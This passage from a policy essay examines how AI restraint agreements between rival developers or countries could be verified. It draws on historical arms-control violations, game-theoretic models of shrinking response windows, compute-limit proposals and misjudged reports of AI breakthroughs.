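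Nobody took the case to the Security Council, which by 2019 had never received a request to investigate a breach of the convention. The United States and Britain dealt with Moscow directly, in a three-way process meant to bring Russia back into compliance. They couldn't restore the balance in Iklé's sense because, as Roberts points out, the United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969 and wasn't going to rebuild them in response to Russia's cheating.

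The Biological Weapons Convention survived Soviet cheating because most members didn't want germ weapons and so had nothing to gain by leaving. But talks on adding a system to check compliance ended in 2001 without agreement (UNIDIR, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022), and Dando and Whitby (2024) thought it unlikely that the treaty would be strengthened quickly. Members did make some use of consultation. After Cuba accused the United States in 1997 of attacking its potato crop with insects, a formal meeting reached no verdict, but both governments were satisfied with how it handled the complaint. NTI still finds considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet programme Russia has dismantled.

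### Iraq's hidden weapons and its missing ones

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the sites it declared. The inspectors missed a large secret weapons programme elsewhere. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council made the country accept inspections anywhere at any time. Even then, they did not learn the programme's full extent until a defector revealed it in 1995.

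Iraq's accusers had been right about its nuclear programme, but they later badly misjudged its other weapons. Koch and colleagues describe how Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 Gulf War without letting anyone verify it, while filing inaccurate declarations and turning inspectors away. The inspectors couldn't account for significant quantities of munitions and chemical and biological agents. American and British leaders believed Iraq still had large stockpiles, and in 2003 they invaded. They found that virtually all the weapons had been gone for years.

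The dispute over Iraq had run through the Security Council for twelve years. The Council's members were united at first, but after a few years several wanted to resume normal relations and trade with Iraq. The NPT survived, and the IAEA's members strengthened its inspections. Under an additional protocol the agency adopted in 1997, countries can give inspectors wider access to search for undeclared activities.

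Iraq's case shows the risk of false alarms as well as of cheating. By 2003 Iraq looked guilty partly because it had destroyed its weapons in secret. An AI developer could make the same mistake by deleting a forbidden model without a witness.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but held up the required inspections until 1992. That year the IAEA analysed samples from its nuclear sites and found that they didn't match its plutonium declaration. The agency was confident the declaration was wrong but couldn't determine how much plutonium was missing. It asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal shortly before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

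The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, but North Korea settled with the United States directly. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, it would receive energy and economic aid in exchange for compliance. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in persuading North Korea's leaders.

The Agreed Framework collapsed in 2002, after eight years, when the United States learned that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003, though the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). After further talks, North Korea promised again in 2005 to disarm, but it tested a nuclear weapon the following year.

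Roberts worried in 2001 that if Iraq and North Korea both openly deployed forbidden weapons, their neighbours might abandon the treaties too. North Korea did become a nuclear power, but South Korea and Japan stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty lasted.

### Russia's missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 to give up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They finished destroying them in 1991, and their right to inspect each other's sites ended ten years later.

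American officials first raised a suspect Russian cruise missile with Moscow in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in 2014. They said Russia had tested the missile to a banned range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher on land, which the treaty did not allow. They were evidently sure of this, since Russia Matters lists four consecutive annual reports, from 2014 to 2017, in which the State Department found Russia in violation.

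According to Podvig and Woolf, the American evidence seems to have been convincing, but the United States shared it only with some NATO allies, not with Russia. It didn't name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, or describe the violation publicly until November 2018. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own, including that land-based American missile-defence launchers could fire banned cruise missiles.

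The treaty had a commission for such disputes, but it didn't formally meet to exchange technical details until late 2016, three years after the first complaint. *Russian Cheating Is Not New*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argued for a long campaign of pressure like Reagan's over the radar, and warned that ending the treaty wouldn't make the United States safer. Instead, the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Both countries were then free to build and deploy the missiles it had banned.

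### Iran's enrichment sites

An Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz that it hadn't declared to the IAEA. Inspectors confirmed early the next year that the plant existed. They soon had little doubt that Iran had concealed nuclear work, but governments disagreed about whether it meant to build a bomb. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it in 2006 to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

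Thirteen years after the Natanz disclosure, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection in a deal with six powers. It had stayed in the NPT throughout. Koch and colleagues note that many members of Congress opposed the deal, partly because they thought it left Iran too many ways to cheat. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the agreed limits. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites, and UN sanctions returned.

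| Case | How others found out | How sure the accuser was | Length of dispute | Procedure | Did the treaty survive? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | US intelligence, 1983 | Sure of the breach, divided about its purpose | 6 years | Joint commission, then national leaders | Yes, until 2002 | The Soviets dismantled the radar |
| Soviet germ weapons | US intelligence, then a defector in 1989 | Firm, but with damaged credibility | From the 1980s to the 1992 admission, with doubts since | Direct talks | Yes | Russia confessed, but members added no inspections |
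| Iraq | Inspectors after the 1991 war, then a defector | Right about the nuclear programme, wrong about stockpiles in 2003 | 12 years | Security Council, then invasion | Yes | The IAEA gained stronger inspection rules |
| North Korea | IAEA samples, 1992 | Sure of a false declaration, unsure how much plutonium was missing | About 10 years until its exit | IAEA, Security Council, direct talks | Yes, without North Korea | North Korea acquired nuclear weapons |
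| Russia's missile | US intelligence, by 2013 | Very sure, but kept the evidence secret | 6 years | Mostly diplomacy outside the treaty's commission | No | Both sides became free to deploy the missiles |
| Iran | Opposition group in 2002, Western governments in 2009 | Sure of the concealment, unsure of the aim | 13 years until the 2015 deal | IAEA, Security Council, negotiation | Yes | Iran accepted limits that later broke down |

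### Why one treaty survived and another collapsed

Only the INF Treaty collapsed, but a treaty with many members can more easily survive losing one. North Korea left the NPT, which still binds nearly every other country. A treaty between two countries ends when either leaves, as would a restraint agreement between the United States and China. The closest comparisons are therefore the disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile. Washington and Moscow argued about each for six years, but only the missile dispute ended with the treaty's collapse.

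How decisive each violation was doesn't explain the difference, since neither the radar nor the missile could have overturned the balance between countries with thousands of nuclear warheads each. A minor violation gives the injured side time to negotiate, but that side may also decide the treaty isn't worth the trouble.

Whether the cheater could back down mattered more. When Shevardnadze confessed, he blamed the Soviet military and claimed that the political leadership had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues find this unbelievable, since the Politburo had approved the radar, but the story let a new government give up its predecessors' project. With the missile, the Obama administration apparently wouldn't discuss a remedy until Russia admitted the violation. Russian leaders weren't prepared to do that, and could say they didn't know what the Americans were alleging.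 The red box on the multi-warhead missile worked partly because nobody had to confess.

Both governments also valued the treaties more in 1989 than in 2019. In 1989 both wanted START and had reason to preserve the ABM Treaty. By 2019 Russia had long expressed reservations about the INF Treaty, and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general. Podvig and Woolf consider such political commitment the main factor. This explanation risks being circular if commitment is judged by whether a treaty survived, but Russia's reservations were on record before the INF Treaty failed, and Gorbachev's interest in START was clear before he gave up the radar.

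Sceptics draw a harsher conclusion from the history. Koch and colleagues studied the disputes over the radar, Iraq and North Korea, along with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty's disarmament clauses, and found that only the radar dispute ended both peacefully and successfully. They think the most important factor may be which side cares more. Germany wanted to become a great power again, while Britain and France were tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the criticism to a century of American practice. The book's foreword describes Americans repeatedly expecting other countries to honour agreements and suffering when they don't.

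Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, argue that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely work and that outright violations are rare, though very damaging when they happen. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases of cheating, so their cases can't show how often treaties fail. Those cases are much stronger evidence that a determined cheater is hard to stop. Roberts, who was more sympathetic to arms control, also found few cases of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime.

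An AI developer that cheats because it expects a single lead to be decisive would be a determined cheater. But its rival would have just as much at stake and might retaliate too quickly, unlike Britain and France, which were too slow to respond.

### How AI differs

American negotiators designed their treaties with Moscow so that a serious violation would still leave time for an adequate response. Six years of argument over the radar did the United States little harm, because a missile defence would have needed interceptors as well as a network of such radars, and each radar took years to build. AI could move much faster. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, and reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far was built in around four months. If a participant with that lead followed the INF timetable, it could lose the lead more than two years before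 the first formal meeting to discuss technical details.

Losing a lead doesn't necessarily mean losing the contest, though, and how quickly an advantage in AI would become decisive is disputed. That depends heavily on how strongly self-improving AI compounds its own gains, and also on how much compute a cheater can hide. If the AI Futures Project is right that a cheater using only the few chips the two governments had failed to find would need more than a decade, participants would have even longer than the six years the Krasnoyarsk dispute took. That estimate wouldn't apply to a cheater that had hidden whole data centres or found a much more efficient way to train.

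AI cheating may also be harder to detect. A large data centre is conspicuous, as the radar was, but a better training method is harder to spot, like germ-weapons research. UNIDIR explains that the usual methods of accounting for materials don't work in biology, because the same equipment and know-how serve peaceful and military purposes, and living organisms reproduce. Inspectors can count chips but not ideas, and a secret training method might come to light only when someone who worked on it talks, as happened with the Soviet programme.

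Finally, the Soviets could return to compliance by tearing down a radar, but a company that deletes a forbidden model still has researchers who remember how they built it. The other participant might therefore insist on learning the method too, or on a lower compute limit for the cheater, before it accepts that the cheater no longer has an advantage.

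## How much time participants have to respond

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal limited enrichment so that Iran, if it broke the deal, would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, giving other governments time to notice and respond. An AI restraint agreement needs a similar margin. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates this margin for a leading country and a follower, and finds that it shrinks as the agreement goes on, even if nobody cheats.

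Suppose A is six months ahead of B when both stop, and B then resumes in secret. B's catch-up time is how long it needs to reach A's frozen level. If B gets there before A responds, it has achieved a breakout. Once A discovers that B has resumed, it needs time to act, for instance to restart idle data centres. This implementation delay uses up part of the catch-up time, and the rest is the response window. If A discovers B's work within that window, it can restart while it is still ahead.

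### Why a six-month lead can take a year to close

B advances by doing its own research and by learning from A, whether by copying A's methods or by training on the output of A's models. In Gan's model, learning from A closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Once A stops, the gap G shrinks at a rate of a + δG, where a is the speed of B's own research and δ is that fixed share. B catches up quickly at first, then slows because there is less left to copy, and has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

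If B's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. A follower that had stayed six months behind the leader entirely through its own research would need six months to catch up. A follower that had stayed equally far behind but got about 80% of its progress from the leader would need 12 months.

Nobody has measured what percentage of B's initial progress comes from A. Gan took two guesses from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and supposes that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the full model, both guesses can be true only if the percentage is 81%.

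### The same gap, less time

Under the agreement, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that B needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, so its research capacity doubles every year. An observer who compared the two countries' best models would see no change. But if B breaks out after 12 months of compliance, it catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12, and if it breaks out after 24 months, it catches up in 5.74. Catch-up time falls more slowly than research capacity grows because extra chips speed up only B's own research, not its learning from A.

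Inspection that is good enough at the start can therefore fail later. Inspectors who always find cheating within ten months would catch a breakout begun on the first day with two months to spare. But if B waited a year before cheating, it would overtake A more than a month before they found out.

### What cheating pays and what monitoring costs

To find out whether the two countries would keep such an agreement, Gan assigns a value to each outcome:

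| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | Both get 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | Both get 1.0 |

These values come from assumptions. A country values its survival at 1 and sole strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither side advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, which is more than cooperation, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

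Monitoring makes cheating riskier. In the model, evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window lasts w months, the chance that A finds nothing in time is e^(−mw). If A does find out, it restarts and both countries get 1.0. B can expect A to do this, because A would get only 0.6 by continuing to wait. B therefore has no reason to cheat as long as

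3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Solving for m gives a minimum of ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w, or 0.383/w. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets each country's loss at 27 per unit of m, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. The two limits meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months long. B's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

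| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Value of cooperating after that cost | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

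At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but each would do better by racing, which is worth 1.0, than by paying for the monitoring. Before month 18.9 the agreement can hold, but it isn't guaranteed to, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

### Why deterrence can work when most breakouts would succeed

At the start of the pause, the required monitoring produces one finding every 31 months on average, but the window lasts only 12 months. A would catch 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% would succeed. B still has no reason to try, because the 32% chance of losing 1.5 cancels out the 68% chance of gaining 0.7 over cooperation.

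This partly answers Iklé's complaint that restoring the balance is a weak deterrent. Going back to the race is a real punishment for a cheater that valued the agreement much more than the race. Iklé would still be right about a country that saw little difference between the two, because it would have little to lose.

A government might reasonably refuse to rely on this, because it would have to trust that its rival weighs the odds as the model assumes and accept a large chance of losing if the rival doesn't. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate of first-day breakouts to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Even if both countries spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring, about half of first-day breakouts would succeed.

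### What moves the date

The end date changes a great deal with the inputs. Gan's results include these:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Implementation delay of one month | 14.8 |
| Implementation delay of two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
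| B matches A's safety research, and A can verify it | 25.5 |
| B gets 41% of its progress from A instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| B has as much compute as A but is six months behind | Never holds |
| A and B are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The first month of implementation delay shortens the agreement by about four months, and a consultation period that postponed the response would also count as delay. Cheaper monitoring can more than offset this. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement holds until month 25.4 even with a two-month delay. With no delay, it holds until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that A would restart on schedule before B could catch up.

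Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making cheating more attractive. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and can accept more monitoring, so they can manage with a window of 5.44 months.

The agreement is much harder to sustain between rivals of similar strength. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up, and every added chip makes it faster. If B has as much compute as A and starts six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. That agreement could start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two are level, B passes A as soon as it cheats, so whether an agreement works depends on how large a lead B needs to win. If six months'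 worth of progress is enough, no agreement works at the standard monitoring cost.

These are probably the better comparisons for two leading companies in the same country, which can be much closer to each other than the United States is to China. They may also apply to the two countries. MIRI guesses that China would take around six months to catch up, which is shorter than the 6.89 months the agreement needs. If that guess is right, the agreement couldn't begin without cheaper monitoring or some way to slow China's catch-up, such as keeping American methods secret. In the model, halving the rate at which B learns from A lengthens B's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

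### How far to trust the numbers

The dates depend on the values placed on survival and control, which Gan acknowledges are not based on evidence. If A expected 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, B would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8. At 60%, it would last less than three months.

The agreement seems to need governments that fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but not so much that they would never race. The game puts the risk that a race ends in catastrophe at 40%, but the scenario that supplies many of the other inputs implies about 80%. At 80%, A would rather stay behind than restart the race. B can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk to 28%, A's threat to restart is believable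 from the first day, but cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only a few days.

The model also treats B as having won once it passes A's frozen level, which is questionable. Suppose B breaks out on the first day and A waits out the whole 36-month pause. B overtakes A but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of A's pace. A restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, at month 39.6. If only that finish matters, B gains nothing by breaking out. The game therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because B can use it against A before A recovers.

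A might cheat too. The main example gives B a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by A, although A's compute is also growing. If A needs 12 months' worth of full-speed progress for a decisive lead, B's time to respond shrinks faster than A's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4. If A must reach AI that outperforms the top experts, the end date doesn't change.

In the model, every finding is true and public. This is its most important simplification for an agreement that has to withstand rumours. Real monitoring would also produce false alarms, so A would sometimes restart the race even though B had kept its word. Gan notes that false findings could make cooperation harder, and that repeated renewals, which the model also omits, could make it easier.

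The real cost of monitoring is also unknown. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that observers can't fully rule out a hidden site with computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though hiding one would be difficult. It estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million chips produced would remain unaccounted for.

For these reasons, month 18.9 is a poor forecast of how long any real treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust. The window shrank in every variation that had one to begin with, and doubling the assumed length of the full-speed takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts) moved the end date by only 0.2 months.

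### When idle compute piles up

Plan A would hold back software while letting compute grow, on a larger scale and for longer than in Gan's example. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. It estimates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that ten times the compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the takeoff would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than it would have been without the deal. If the deal broke down in 2040, it would be about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

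Software advances would also accumulate, since researchers could study and publish methods that the agreement forbade anyone to use. A cheater could then adopt them all at once. More companies and countries would have enough compute to cheat, and each would have a reason to do so first if it suspected another was preparing to.

Forethought's figures are much harsher than Gan's partly because Forethought assumes a larger benefit from compute. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research only about three times faster. Gan also considers a different kind of cheater, a follower that is trying to close a gap and does only as much research of its own as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Forethought is worried about a project with huge data centres that goes all the way to superintelligence.

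The planners' estimate of more than a decade covers only a cheater with hidden chips. According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort to divert chips that began a year before the deal could secure between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. A cheater that used declared data centres, after defeating the monitoring or leaving the agreement, would move faster, and finding more hidden chips would not stop it. Against this kind of cheating, Plan A relies on a threat to destroy the cheater's data centres, which comes too late if detection takes longer than the takeoff.

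A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time however many chips are available. An experiment that needs a week to produce a result won't produce it in a day with more compute. This is a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day. But even if the speed-up in 2040 were only a tenth of Forethought's figure, the takeoff would last six days, which is very little time for two governments to work out what has happened and agree on what to do.

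The AI Futures Project accepts that compute held back from research could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved. This would add little harm if a fast takeoff was coming anyway and would almost certainly have ended in disaster. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a fast takeoff, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avert.

### Limiting hardware first

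Forethought proposes reversing the order. Governments would first ban new data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would stop B's catch-up time from falling, because it falls only when B's compute grows. But the model assumes software doesn't improve. Under Forethought's proposal it would, and each improvement would make existing chips more productive, including any that a cheater had hidden.

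Forethought concedes two main drawbacks. The first is leaks, because a secret project can obtain a better algorithm much more easily than it can obtain a data centre. Tighter security would help, as would favouring methods that work only at large scale. The second is that capabilities gained from compute are probably safer than those gained from new software. With plenty of compute, developers can run large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient designs may reason in ways people can't follow.

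Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall but would start with the hardware limit because it is easier to undo. Governments that had limited hardware could build more data centres later. If they had built the data centres first and then found they couldn't detect cheating fast enough, they would have to destroy very valuable property.

*Additional research for Plan A* describes a plan that mainly limits compute as easier to enforce, and encourages someone to work it out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But nobody has yet worked out such a plan in as much detail as Plan A.

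A hardware limit would make a breakthrough report less frightening, since a rival with fewer chips could do less with the discovery. It would also make many reports harder to check, since most remaining advances would come from software.

### How much the first to cheat would gain

A simpler way to compare designs is by how much each would improve the chance that the first party to break the agreement wins the race that follows. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in compliance checks, prefer the design that improves it least.

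In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. Cheating is worse than keeping the agreement as long as the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the first defector's chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable while the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. The model probably understates the appeal of cheating, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge.

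Aarne and Petrie use this test to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only report what they are doing, so a participant can break the rules at any time, but its rival can respond in kind as soon as it finds out. In the other, the chips block forbidden work, but a participant that secretly got around the block could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the reporting design to be more stable in most cases, although it leaves both sides with a large stock of unrestricted compute that could make a race very fast.

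They make an exception for a world in which a short burst of cheating could be decisive before anyone responded. With nearly continuous monitoring, a cheater might have only hours, and in April 2025 they didn't find it plausible that hours would be enough. If Forethought is even roughly right about 2040, that could become plausible after a decade of adding chips. Participants that start with chips that only report may then need to switch to chips that enforce the limits, and they would have to agree on the switch before the chip stockpile grew that large.

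## Judging an uncertain report

The chief executive with the half-idle data centre has only an engineer's story, whereas the countries in Gan's model receive only true findings. He has to decide how much to believe the story and how sure he needs to be before he acts. If he waits for certainty, he may run out of time, but if he restarts the data centre at every rumour, a false alarm will eventually end the agreement.

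### Alarms that were false or inflated

American intelligence analysts raised two famous false alarms during the 1950s. The first was the "bomber gap", a fear that the Soviet Union was building far more long-range bombers than the United States. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog, a commission set up in 1953 found that the best information on Soviet factories and bases came from German maps from the Second World War, which covered nothing east of the Urals. Howard Stoertz, who joined the staff of the Board of National Estimates in 1956, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* how the fear faded. Between 1956 and 1958, analysts noticed that the expected bombers weren't appearing in military units and didn't seem to be leaving the factories.

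In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the US Air Force projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its figure for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union had deployed two by then. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the original estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and describes two administrations struggling to make policy in response to a Soviet advantage that didn't exist.

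That correction took about four years. The first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of plausible missile numbers. But Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that only a mission in late 1961 proved there weren't fields of missiles in unexplored parts of Siberia. An official estimate in September 1961 put the Soviet total at no more than 25, according to Military Wiki, and by then the United States was well ahead. British analysts had worked from much the same raw intelligence and judged the Soviet intercontinental programme more accurately because they began with different assumptions, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

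The best-known false alarm about AI began in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two anonymous sources who said researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The sources said the letter was one of several reasons for the dismissal. The discovery was a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve grade-school maths problems. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and couldn't verify what Q* could do.

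Other journalists soon found people who contradicted the story. One source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter, though Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that this was one anonymous source against two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied that it had received a letter and said it wasn't clear that anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). In May 2026, the former director Helen Toner testified in a lawsuit that there had been "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, and described a pattern involving his candour and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

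Q* was real. According to TechCentral, OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry by July 2024. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reported its release as o1 that September. It was an important advance in reasoning, but nothing like a threat to humanity, and people outside OpenAI had to wait ten months to try it. Meanwhile, other rumours became attached to Q*. The Decoder wondered whether it explained an anonymous leaker's post from September 2023, which said that OpenAI had achieved human-level AI "internally", and a remark by Altman about pushing back "the veil of ignorance". These fragments seemed to confirm one another, but they could all have referred to a single project, or the leaker could have been joking.

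In January 2025 investors misread a true figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3, the model underlying R1, at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. It stated that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. People compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell almost 17% (Kahn, 2025). The investor Gavin Baker pointed out the exclusion that same day (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's shares recovered by about 8% the next day, according to Data Center Dynamics.

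Within days, a competitor, Amodei, published a fuller correction in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he counted V3's weaker performance against the best American models of the previous year as another factor of two. A cost eight times lower than theirs would have been normal, so he judged DeepSeek to be "on-trend at best". DeepSeek as a whole had also spent far more than $6 million. SemiAnalysis estimated its spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Amodei was also arguing for tighter export controls on China, so he had reasons to play the news down, but DeepSeek's own report supports his main point. He also had to correct his earlier statement to interviewers that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100 chips, because the reports described a mixture that included weaker ones.

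Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 was the real innovation, and it had been public for a month before investors panicked. Their alarm was therefore late as well as exaggerated, and the caveat that should have calmed them had already been published.

The next mistaken report came from OpenAI's own staff. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists such problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Bloom replied almost immediately, and The Decoder reported that the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

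Weil's post was a good reason to trust OpenAI's announcements less, but not to expect slow progress on such problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine, in 2026 an OpenAI model solved an Erdős problem from 1946, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

### How a rumour set off the Navier–Stokes effort

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. They almost immediately set a new internal model to work on the remaining problems, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes. About 88 hours later, OpenAI's agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal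 check by computer.

OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. It was inflated, since the two had solved related problems, including one about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, but not the prize problem. The version that reached Buckmaster also credited Anthropic, although the two were working privately. He heard it from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, who had heard it from somebody else.

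The two sides disagree about what else OpenAI had. Buckmaster says information about his work had reached the company before it sent its first prompt. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. In a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of this work before publication. OpenAI said at first that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that their private work trained the model.

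Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort, which should worry anyone drafting a restraint agreement. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the work was a personal collaboration and that people seemed confused about which problem it solved. The mathematician replied the same day, asking for details and offering compute, but Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. OpenAI still believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, and offered them a joint announcement only after finishing its own proof. An inflated report that nobody had fully corrected had led to a real breakthrough in less than a week. Willison asks whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now trigger millions of dollars of spending. The same could happen with a new way to train AI, since a rival that hears the method exists knows that a search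 is worth paying for.

We can't estimate from these cases what share of breakthrough reports are false, because the cases are well known for having gone wrong. But asking only whether a report is true or false is often too crude. Q* existed, DeepSeek's figure was accurate and Buckmaster had proved something important, but people misjudged how large the advance was or what it meant. How quickly they corrected these errors depended mostly on who could see the evidence. Bloom could refute Weil from his own website, whereas American analysts needed a new kind of satellite to get the evidence.

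### From a report to a probability

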